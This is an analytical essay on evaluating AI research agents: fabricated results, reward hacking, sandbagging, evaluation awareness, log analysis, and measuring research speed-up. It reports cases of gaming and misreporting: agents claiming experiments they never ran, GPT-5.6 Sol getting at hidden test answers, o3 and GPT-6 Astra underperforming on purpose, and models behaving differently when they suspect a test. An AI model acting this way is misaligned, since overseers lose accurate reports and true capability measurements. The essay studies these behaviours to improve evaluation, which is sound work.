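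The agents' failures were very similar to those in CRUX, although the problems came from plasma physics, quantum computing, chemistry and other fields. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs. In 58 of them the agent was too easy on its own work, and in 34 it recognised that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall instead of trying again. Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments, left four of them out of the program that launched them, and then built its completeness check from the same program. The check therefore reported 41 of 41 runs finished. GPT-5.6 Sol admitted in its notes that its method had missed the target, then moved on to writing the paper.

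The two studies seem to conflict on honesty. CRUX found no significant misrepresentation by Opus 4.8, while all 15 of that model's papers failed Lee and colleagues' honesty check. This is partly because the studies used different definitions. CRUX looked for results that the agent had hidden or misrepresented to make its case stronger, whereas Lee and colleagues' rubric also fails a paper if its code doesn't quite match its description. But nine of the 15 papers claimed work that the agent had never done, which would count as misrepresentation under either definition. CRUX had told its main agent to double-check the subagents, which may have made a difference. CRUX also examined far fewer runs.

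### Can models predict the rest of a paper?

An agent that has to produce a whole paper can fail at planning or at execution. A 2026 forum post describes an informal experiment that tests planning alone. The researchers took four recent papers on AI alignment, kept the headline finding of each, and removed the follow-up experiments. Seven models then tried to predict the missing experiments, making up to 64 proposals at a time. An Opus 4.8 judge counted an experiment as recovered if a proposal changed the same factor or set up the same control, regardless of the result it predicted.

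Results varied more between papers than between models. Together, the models recovered all eight missing experiments from one paper but only two of seven from another. The second paper found that a model trained partly on recipes with poisonous fish behaves well until a prompt mentions fish or the sea. Most of its missing experiments dealt with a training technique that none of the models connected with this finding. When the researchers revealed one of those experiments as a hint, three of the models sometimes guessed a closely related one, but they never guessed the two deepest ones.

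Newer and larger models had no clear advantage. With 64 proposals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as Fable 5 on all four papers, and GPT-5.5 did best on the more predictable ones. These results are a poor basis for ranking the models' research ability, because a good experiment gets no credit if the human authors hadn't thought of it. For example, the judge gave one model no credit for proposing to make the fish recipes harmless and the others poisonous, which seems like a sensible way to test whether the effect depends on fish.

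Using public papers also brings back the risk of contamination. To check for it, the researchers showed each model the shortened paper and asked whether it recognised the work. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 claimed to recognise one paper, so the researchers excluded their results for it. A commenter working on a similar test pointed out that neither model could have seen that paper in training, because Haiku 4.5 was released before the paper and Sonnet 4.6's training data ended months before the paper came out. Both models had presumably made up the claim.

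The researchers conceded that they had the dates wrong and then tested whether the models could name a paper's authors from its title. No model could name any author of the disputed paper. For the fish paper, three models named four of the five authors, but those four had written a well-known earlier paper on the same subject, so the models could have guessed. The commenter thought it would be better to ask a model for everything it remembers about a paper and compare its answer with that of a model too old to know the paper. Both sides doubted that memory had affected the results. The commenter was more worried about the small samples and about whether the prompts had brought out the models' best work.

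This dispute is a good reason to use unpublished questions. A model's report of which papers it has seen can include one it can't have seen, and presumably could also omit one it has. If the findings aren't public, an evaluator doesn't have to rely on that report.

| Study | Task | Judge | Guard against contamination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer the question of an unpublished paper | The paper's authors, who knew an agent had written the answer | Findings not yet public | Two papers, both rejected |
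| Lee and colleagues | Carry out a follow-up that a scientist had proposed | An AI judge using conditions the scientist had approved | No known published answer | None of 135 papers passed |
| Prediction experiment | Propose a published paper's missing experiments | An AI judge comparing proposals with the paper | Recent papers and disputed memory tests | From 2 of 7 to 8 of 8 recovered by all models together |

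Lee and colleagues have published the benchmark and the agents' papers, so a later agent with internet access could read what earlier agents tried and where they fell short. It could then score higher without being a better researcher.

CRUX's two rejections were in the summer of 2026 and involved Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The planned follow-up is to use GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. On Lee and colleagues' problems, Opus 5.5 met 80% of the science and file requirements, compared with 60% for Opus 4.8, so a newer model might well do better on a shadow evaluation too. But many of those requirements specify what the agent should do next, which it has to work out itself in a shadow evaluation.

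## How can an evaluator tell whether a score reflects what the agent can do?

A score understates an agent's ability if the evaluator failed to elicit the agent's best work or if the agent was sandbagging. It overstates that ability if the agent was reward hacking or had unrecorded help from people.

Whether underestimating or overestimating the agent matters more depends on the claim. Suppose an agent writes ten papers and experts reject them all. The company might cite this as evidence that its model can't do research alone and needs no stronger safeguards. That conclusion fails if the agent had a broken tool, ran out of money or held back. If the experts had accepted two of the papers, the same problems would only mean that the agent may be even better. The evaluator would instead have to rule out that the agent had made up its results or that a person had repaired its experiments.

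It is harder to show that an agent lacks an ability than that it has one. If the agent succeeds once without cheating, it can do the work at least sometimes. But even after ten failures, it might still be able to do the work under different conditions.

### Getting the agent's best work

Small faults in a test can hide a lot of ability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from several evaluators, including Apollo Research, where coauthor Marius Hobbhahn works. In many evaluations, tool-use errors accounted for at least half of the failed tasks. The nonprofit Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability.

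The choice of scaffold matters partly because companies now train their models to work well in their own scaffolds. A model that fails in a common open-source scaffold may therefore succeed in the one it was trained for. An evaluator who wants to argue that a model lacks an ability should try more than one scaffold and report the best result.

Budgets can also be too small. In one set of cybersecurity tests, each doubling of the number of tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by about the same amount, up to 50 million tokens. A test that stopped early would have recorded a lower ability. But agents don't always use their whole budget, and CRUX's agents left most of their money unspent. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined agents trying to improve chip designs. The median run stopped after 19% of its allotted time, and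 on every task the best run stopped later than the worst.

The number of attempts can change the result even more. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, it succeeds in all *k* attempts with probability pᵏ. With *p* = 0.5 and five attempts, that is 3%, while the chance of at least one success is 97%. The 97% is more relevant to whether a company could get the work done by running the agent repeatedly, and the 3% to whether anyone could rely on a single run.

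When an agent makes several attempts at a task with no answer key, someone has to judge which attempt succeeded. If expert judges read five of the agent's papers and count only the best, they have done part of the agent's job. The evaluator could instead have the agent choose which paper to submit, and have the judges grade that one first. Grading the other four afterwards would show whether the agent had written a better paper and failed to recognise it.

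Faulty tasks especially distort the stricter measure, the share of tasks an agent solves five times out of five. τ-Bench Airline tests agents on airline customer service. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks, including answer keys that contradicted the airline's stated policy. When they excluded those tasks, the share solved five times out of five, averaged across agents, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

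A model may also refuse the task. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it had underestimated models' hacking ability because some ended the test abruptly and others quietly stopped engaging. A refusal matters to anyone studying how the model will behave in use, but it is weak evidence of what the model could do if it didn't refuse.

### Recording human help

People who run a long experiment sometimes have to step in, and some kinds of help matter more than others. When the CRUX team patched the software that kept crashing, the agent could continue its own research. The team's request for a clearer rewrite affected the finished paper but not the experiments. If someone had told the personas agent to try ten traits instead of five, that person would have done some of the research.

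An evaluator can decide before the run what help is acceptable, then save every message to the agent with the time and the reason for sending it. The record should include automatic messages, since an instruction to keep working can change when an agent stops and what it tries next. Judges should see this record alongside the paper. If a person influenced a research decision, the evaluator could restart the agent from a copy saved just before the help and see how it does alone. Without that rerun, the result shows only what the agent and the person could do together.

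### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR had access to the model's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, which should reduce refusals. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold, and the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating.

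| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In some cases the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

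Each way of scoring cheating attempts makes a different assumption about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, which will sometimes be wrong, so this method tends to underestimate ability. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it may have been unable to do. Leaving them out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

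According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest of three estimates put GPT-5.6 roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest was equivalent to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR considered none of the three robust.

METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI R&D, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. The conclusion may well be right, but those scores came from OpenAI, the company whose model METR was evaluating. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

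Closing the loopholes and running the tasks again would be better than choosing between the three numbers. Clearer instructions may also help. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* says that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. The article also reports results from CheatBench, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety runs to track how often models take shortcuts. Rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. Because the rates differ so much, a rule for counting cheating could change some models' scores far more than others'.

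A drop in visible cheating may mean only that a model has become better at hiding it. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice. If a later model seemed much better behaved, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection.

### What counts as cheating in a paper?

Cheating on a coding task usually breaks a definite rule, such as a ban on looking at the answers, but the faults that make a research paper misleading come in degrees, and human researchers commit them too. An agent might run 20 experiments and report only the five that worked. It might compare its new method with an older one it had barely tuned, or test one small model and write as if the result held for all models. Any of these could be deliberate, careless or reasonable. For example, some of the unreported experiments may have had bugs.

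An agent can also mislead readers because it has misread its own results. Shi and colleagues compared what agents said about their experiments with the logged results. Only 16% of the results that agents called improvements on the nanoGPT speedrun beat the run's best so far, compared with 29% on the chip-design tasks. Much of the problem in the speedrun was chance, since running the same recipe twice changed the loss by more than most changes to the recipe did. The agents then used these false successes as the starting point for 60% of their follow-up experiments.

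An agent that believes a lucky result has made a mistake, but one that reruns the same recipe with different random seeds and submits the luckiest run is reward hacking under Shi and colleagues' rules. A reader who saw only the final paper couldn't tell which the agent did.

An evaluator could more easily tell misrepresentation from weak research by requiring each paper to come with a list of every experiment the agent ran, with reasons for leaving any out of the paper. A claim that contradicts the agent's own records would then count as misrepresentation, while a disclosed but weak control would only lower the grade. The list has to come from the logs, because an agent's summary may leave things out too. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's own safety document describes both newer models as more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they report on their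 work.

Some cases would remain disputed. The evaluator could then publish the results under more than one rule, as METR did. For example, it could report the share of papers accepted with and without those that raised concerns about honesty.

### Does it matter if the agent knows it is a test?

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, became a practical concern when models began to reason about the consequences of their scores. In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes answered science questions wrongly on purpose because it expected a penalty for doing too well. Kirgis and colleagues recount this case and another in which o3 considered underperforming but answered honestly. The score from the second case would look normal, and an evaluator would have to read the model's written reasoning to learn that it had considered underperforming.

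In a study that METR published in November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI investigators explore 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a honeypot, a trap designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. A model with this ability could behave well in alignment evaluations and hold back in capability evaluations, though the ability alone doesn't show that any model does.

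Knowing it is being tested doesn't always make a model behave better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in real use of Codex. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Yet all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

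Wrong guesses about the test's purpose may be part of the explanation. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing them.

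Anthropic looks inside its models for signs that they are aware of being evaluated. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, an AI judge connected such signs to a concrete choice the model made. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much those choices changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

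In a research task, an evaluator can avoid some of these difficulties by telling the agent that experts will grade its paper. The agent then has no hidden test to discover. Knowing about the grading may make it try harder, but won't give it a good research idea that it couldn't otherwise have had. This knowledge is therefore unlikely to make the agent seem much more capable than it is, provided that the evaluator catches fabricated results.

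Telling an agent that it is being tested could make it seem more honest than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a honeypot task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this result comes from a single environment. If the result holds more widely, an openly declared test could measure research ability fairly well but underestimate how often the agent would cheat in a company's everyday research.

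Telling the agent the purpose of an evaluation doesn't rule out sandbagging, because the agent may dislike the purpose or fear the consequences of a high score. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's researchers, who noticed that during safety research GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, presented as either safety research or capabilities work. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that the model met about 10% of the hidden requirements when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work.

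OpenAI's researchers found no evidence that the model's underperformance on safety tasks was strategic. One explanation is that the model treated these tasks as suspicious and did worse on them instead of refusing openly. Telling it to be careful made the gap between safety tasks and other tasks 50% larger. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who used only safety questions would have underestimated what the model could do. GPT-5.6 Sol did not show the effect, so the evaluator would have to compare the two kinds of task again for each new model. In most of the sessions that first raised concern, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, so an evaluator could not have relied on reading the reasoning instead.

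### Reading the agent's records

Log analysis means systematically examining what an agent received, did and submitted. The log should include the full instructions, every action and its result, any available reasoning, and the grader's decision. Kirgis and colleagues argue that scores need to be checked this way because even careful evaluation designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent might take.

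An evaluator who suspects that agents are raising their scores by picking lucky runs first has to decide what the analysis should establish. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that agents do this, but estimating how much it raises the average score requires a method that misses few cases and wrongly flags few honest runs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also starts with the purpose of the analysis, and uses logs from 40 cybersecurity challenges to check whether an evaluation worked as intended.

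Next, the evaluator checks that nothing important is missing from the logs. Without the original instructions, for example, nobody can tell whether a shortcut was against the rules. The evaluator then writes a rubric for recognising the behaviour, refines it on some logs, and compares the results of applying it to other logs with people's judgments of them. Finally, the evaluator checks how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. If agents cheat almost only in runs that fail anyway, the cheating can't have raised the scores much.

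AI models usually have to do most of the reading, and they make mistakes. On τ-Bench, Kirgis and colleagues tested whether two models could find the tasks that people had identified as faulty. GPT-5 found 92% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 96%, but about a third of the tasks GPT-5 flagged and a quarter of those Sonnet flagged were not faulty. This is good enough for screening if people check the flagged cases. Human verdicts are also imperfect. A team at Amazon independently examined the same 50 tasks and agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41.

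Shi and colleagues turned log analysis into a way to score open-ended research without an answer key. Their method, Open-Endedness Bench, works in four stages:

1. A program converts the log into steps, each containing an action, its result and the agent's notes.
2. A language model picks out actions and statements, such as a check, a belief or a prediction. It must quote the log for each one, and a program discards any quotation that doesn't appear there.
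3. The model answers narrow questions, such as whether a check tests a particular prediction. It answers each question three times, and the majority decides.
4. A program connects the statements to the actions that tested them and calculates the scores.

An agent gets no credit for a statement unless an action tested it, so thoughtful-sounding notes can't earn points alone. Three of the scores cover the use of evidence, the design of experiments and the response to contradicted ideas. They average measures of the form

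score = opportunities taken / opportunities offered.

For example, every experiment is an opportunity to read the result and draw a conclusion. One agent launched 62 experiments. For 30 of them, it read the result and drew a conclusion that it didn't later withdraw, so it scored 30/62, or 0.48. The fourth score, for avoiding reward hacking, is 1 / (1 + *k*), where *k* is the number of violations, so a single violation lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

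Shi and colleagues applied the method to 119 existing runs and compared the results with PostTrainBench's cheating checks. PostTrainBench's auditors had found 11 runs that used test questions or a forbidden model, and Open-Endedness Bench flagged 10 of them. It missed the other because the log did not include the script that prepared the training data. It also flagged 13 runs that the auditors had not marked as cheating. Some of these may be false alarms, but Open-Endedness Bench also has broader rules, which cover practices such as picking a lucky seed.

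The other scores are harder to trust as comparisons between models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.08 for its experiments on PostTrainBench, while GLM-5.2 scored 0.51. Shi and colleagues explain that models score low on this measure when their records omit their reasoning, because the method can't distinguish unwritten reasoning from a lack of reasoning. The score for how a model responds when its ideas are contradicted also changed by an average of 0.16 when the same judge scored the same record again, compared with an average difference of 0.25 between models.

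### Is a good process evidence of a good result?

A sound process makes a result more believable, but a careful agent may still eliminate one dead end after another and finish with nothing.

Shi and colleagues compared agents' success with simple counts of what the agents did. The number of steps had almost no correlation with success (0.03), while the number of new ideas first tested in the second half of a run had a moderate one (0.53). On nine of ten tasks, the best run tested more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. The researchers did not report whether agents with better scores for handling evidence also got better results.

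Late ideas may not have caused the success, because a more capable model may both have more ideas and use them better. When the same model attempted a task twice, the better run tried more late ideas in 11 of 16 pairs, which could easily be chance. All of these tasks had automatic scores, so the relationship could differ for open questions.

The runs came from agents that had no information about Open-Endedness Bench. If developers trained agents on its scores, the agents might learn to produce good-looking records of pointless but properly tested ideas. Shi and colleagues included defences against empty claims, but they have not yet tested how far an agent could raise its scores by optimising for them.

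## How can an evaluator measure how much AI speeds up research?

An agent that can't carry out a research project alone may still save people a lot of time. To measure the saving, an evaluator has to study people at work, usually in a randomised controlled trial, where chance decides who gets the agent's help. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such studies. They define uplift as the change in people's performance on a task compared with what would have happened otherwise. They call the term a misnomer because some studies find that AI fails to improve people's work or makes it worse.

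### Faster than what?

Suppose a researcher needs 12 hours to debug an experiment by hand, 6 hours with last year's model and 4 hours with this year's. The uplift from this year's model is 3 compared with no AI and 1.5 compared with last year's model. Both figures are correct, but if one company published the first and another published the second, the companies would look very different even if their researchers used the same tools.

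Comparing work done with AI to work done without it shows AI's total effect, but requires people who are willing to work without AI. Comparing a new model with last year's is easier to arrange and shows how much the new model adds. An evaluator can multiply the speedups from such comparisons if the task and the kind of people stay the same. For example, if people work 2 times as fast with last year's model as with no AI, and 1.5 times as fast with the new model as with last year's, they work 3 times as fast with the new model as with no AI.

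An evaluator can also compare each person's work with and without AI by letting them use it on only some of their tasks. This reduces the effect of differences between people, because a fast worker is fast on both sets of tasks. The evaluator still has to choose the AI tasks at random, because workers would otherwise use AI where it helps most.

The obvious way to measure the speedup across a whole company is to compare its recent progress with its past pace. METR's November assessment of Anthropic did this, using March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This comparison covers everything the company does, but its staff, methods and computing power also changed in that time, so the evaluator has to work out how much of the difference AI caused.

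The AI system can also change during a study. Paskov and colleagues warn that a developer may update a model or its safety filters midway, so that early and late participants use different tools. Using the same version of the model throughout avoids this, but the result may be out of date by publication.

### Three measures of one working day

Even when everyone agrees on the comparison, the answer depends on which tasks the evaluator counts, because people who have AI choose different tasks. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) defines three measures:

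- Uplift on old tasks is the time that people's pre-AI tasks took without AI, divided by the time the same tasks take with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the time that people's current tasks would have taken without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Uplift in value is the value of the work people do with AI, divided by the value of what they did in the same time without it.

METR illustrates these with a software engineer who has eight hours a day to write documents and pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. A document takes one hour with or without AI. A pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of the day's work is

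value = √(documents × pull requests),

so a day spent only on documents is worth nothing. The engineer does best by giving each kind of work four hours, both before and after AI arrives.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents written | 4 | 4 |
| Pull requests written | 0.8 | 4 |
| Value of the day's work | 1.79 | 4 |

The old tasks (four documents and 0.8 of a pull request) took eight hours and now take 4.8 with AI, an uplift of 1.67. The new tasks take eight hours with AI and would have taken 24 without it, an uplift of 3. The uplift in value is 4 / 1.79, or 2.24. A company could truthfully report that AI had raised this engineer's productivity by 67%, 124% or 200%, depending on the measure.

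Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, treat the general case. A person divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks so as to get the most value, and AI reduces the time that some of the tasks take. Under some simplifying assumptions,

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

Measuring the speedup on old tasks gives too low a figure because it leaves out the benefit of moving time to work that AI has made faster. The figure for new tasks is too high because they include work that nobody would have spent the time to do without AI. METR calls the extreme cases "Cadillac tasks". Suppose a researcher has an agent build an interactive display for an experiment that will be over tomorrow. If the display takes an hour with the agent and would have taken 80 hours by hand, the uplift on this task is 80, though the research has hardly benefited.

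METR's study of its own staff's coding transcripts fits this pattern. It was meant only to set an upper limit on the speedup. Transcripts record the tasks people chose to give an agent, so they tend to show AI at its most helpful.

The ordering holds only if people know how much AI helps with each task and plan accordingly. METR notes that people may misjudge this or, because they want to learn, use AI on tasks where it is slower, and that either could reverse the ordering. Uplift in value is the measure that matters for the pace of research, but when the work has no answer key, someone has to judge what it was worth, so evaluators have mostly measured time.

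### Trials with and without AI

In METR's first trial, in early 2025, sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed that it had made them faster. The tools are long out of date, but the developers' mistake is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

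In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

At face value, the returning developers had become about 1.2 times as fast with AI as without it, though both intervals in the second trial are consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

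A few missing tasks like that can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, an uplift of 1.9. If the developer holds back the long task, the trial measures no uplift. METR takes some comfort that the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, but this is reassuring only if the missing tasks don't account for most of the time saved.

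METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Time measurements became less reliable too, because some developers ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy. Others said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, and some didn't finish tasks they had to do without AI.

In February 2026 METR announced that it was changing the design. One option was to run shorter, more intensive trials for higher pay, so that more people would follow the rules. Another was to have each participant use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. That would stop people from choosing which tasks to withhold, but enthusiasts could still refuse to take part. METR would also need more participants, because people differ so much in speed.

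*We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests using old data, so that nobody has to give up AI for the study. Evaluators timed many people on tasks before AI was much help, and METR's time-horizon tasks are a good source of such data. An evaluator could give the same tasks to engineers with today's tools and express the result as the hours an unassisted engineer would have needed in 2022. However, the tasks must not have leaked into the models' training data, and they must resemble current research. The old tasks also include none of the projects that people attempt only because they have AI.

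### One task and two models

METR's November pilot gave everyone the same script to speed up. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the people with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. METR therefore estimates the speed-up as

8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8.

This design removes the main problems of the earlier trial. Everyone gets a capable model, so participants have less reason to refuse, and nobody can withhold the tasks on which AI helps most. An evaluator could also hide which model each participant has, though experienced users might guess. In a trial with a no-AI group, participants in that group know they have no AI, and their expectations may affect how hard they work.

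The 1.8 is the gain from one model to another, not from AI as a whole. It also depends on how the slower group progressed. If the people with Opus 4.6 had reached their eight-hour result after five hours and then stopped improving, a fairer estimate of the speed-up would be 5 / 4.4, or about 1.1. Progress in optimisation work often slows like this, so an evaluator should compare the two groups at several levels of performance.

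The pilot timed only people's active hours. If an agent can keep working while its user does something else, a study that counts active hours may find a large saving of labour even though the result arrives no sooner. A company short of researchers would care most about saving labour, but the pace of AI progress also depends on when results arrive.

METR publishes such notes with less review than its research papers, and this one covers a single task that a program can score. For an open research question, the evaluator would need another way to tell when one group had caught up with the other. The evaluator could save each participant's draft every two hours and have experts grade the drafts without knowing when each was saved or which model the participant used. But a single expert's grade is so noisy that the evaluator would need many graders or many participants to detect a difference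 as small as the one between two successive models.

### Asking people how much faster they are

Surveys are much cheaper than trials and can cover any kind of work, including research that nobody knows how to score. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, who reported that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median factor of 1.4 to 2. The workers expected that factor to grow, though METR sees reasons to be sceptical of the size they reported.

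The main difficulty is that people have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI. The developers in the first trial were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, even though they had just done similar tasks with and without it. People may also be more likely to remember the afternoon when an agent did a week's work than the many small delays when it went wrong.

The wording of a survey question also affects the answer. If a worker thinks of today's tasks and imagines doing them without AI, the answer will be close to uplift on new tasks, which can be much higher than uplift in value. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR still thinks carefully chosen questions, combined with records of how people spend their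 time, could produce useful signals.

Scientists outside AI companies are also optimistic. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) surveyed scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers, and 98% of respondents expected AI to raise the rate of discovery in their field. The most common reason they gave was that research tasks would get done faster. All three researchers have ties to OpenAI, and people who signed up for the plan probably think better of AI than their colleagues do. Even if the respondents are right about their own tasks, discovery may speed up much less.

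### Bottlenecks

Suppose a share *f* of a project's time goes to work that AI makes *s* times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s).

If a project takes ten weeks and AI does six weeks' worth of the work ten times faster, those six weeks shrink to 0.6 but the other four remain. The project then takes 4.6 weeks, a speed-up of about 2.2 times. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take four weeks, so the speed-up can't exceed 2.5 times. This limit is called Amdahl's law, and it comes from the study of computer programs in which only some parts can run in parallel.

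Evaluators can easily overestimate *s* by leaving out the time people spend checking AI's work. Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up on AI's output, for example to check or revise it, after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed more expertise. If people in the ten-week project spend 1.8 weeks checking the work AI did in 0.6 weeks, the project takes 6.4 weeks and the speed-up falls from 2.2 to 1.6.

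Evaluators can also easily overestimate *f*. A researcher may spend 60% of working hours writing code, but if much of that happens during a long training run, speeding up that coding won't finish the project sooner. The relevant share is the part of the schedule that would shrink if the work took less time. To estimate it, an evaluator would need a record of what each project was waiting for, and when.

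The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, so it gives METR's uplift on old tasks. The engineer in METR's example spent half the day on pull requests, which became five times faster, and 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 5) is again 1.67. But the engineer's uplift in value was 2.24, above even the formula's limit of 2 when half the work gets no faster, because extra pull requests could partly make up for the lack of extra documents. Similarly, a research team that gets no better at choosing experiments might make up for it by running many more. Whether 2.5 is a real limit for the ten-week project therefore depends on how well the faster work can substitute for the slower work.

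### Does eight times the code mean twice the research?

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared code as they did before AI. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone give individual researchers at Anthropic an uplift above 2. He describes the assumptions and conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with them. He also says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

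A simple model shows how such a conclusion can follow. Let *a* be the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and suppose that

value = codeᵃ × other work¹⁻ᵃ.

For METR's engineer, *a* is one half. In this model, people who want the most value spend the same share of their time on coding, however fast it becomes. If they produce eight times as much code, then coding is eight times faster and the amount of other work stays the same. The uplift in value is 8ᵃ, which is 2 when *a* is one third.

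The answer depends on that share and on whether the additional code is as useful as the old. Agents may write longer programs for the same job, or people may merge changes they wouldn't have bothered to write. If half of the new code adds nothing, the useful amount has grown only fourfold.

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Uplift if all the code is useful | Uplift if half of it is useful |
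|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| One third | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| One half | 2.8 | 2.0 |

METR raised a similar doubt about an earlier estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by roughly 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for a task by 80%, making the task five times faster. This gives 0.11 × ln 5, or about 0.18. METR objects that the saving applies to the particular jobs people bring to Claude, such as translating a paragraph, and probably not to everything in the same category of work. If people move towards the jobs that have become quicker, they can save a very large share of the time on those jobs and still produce almost no extra value. Merged code could have shifted in the same way, from difficult changes to easy ones.

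The model also assumes that more code can partly make up for a lack of other work. Suppose instead that each project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and that researchers used to spend half their time on each. If coding took no time, they could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as many projects. As a commenter on Kwa's post points out, they would then need only twice as much code. Code at Anthropic increased eightfold, so either code can replace some of the other work there, or much of the code does little to advance projects. In the first case the uplift may well be above 2, but in the second it could be lower.

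Another commenter's experience points to the second possibility. Their team can now test product ideas more quickly, but finds good ones about as often as before. Product development isn't AI research, and testing an idea in a week instead of a month is still a benefit. But anyone who measured that benefit by how much code the team produced would greatly overestimate it.

In Kwa's favour, his figure covers only coding agents. Researchers also use AI to read papers, analyse data and plan experiments, so the total uplift could be higher than a calculation from code suggests. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's records could test the weakest assumption by asking engineers to rate how much each change mattered in random samples merged before and after the agents arrived. The evaluator could also check how much of the code was still in use a few months later.

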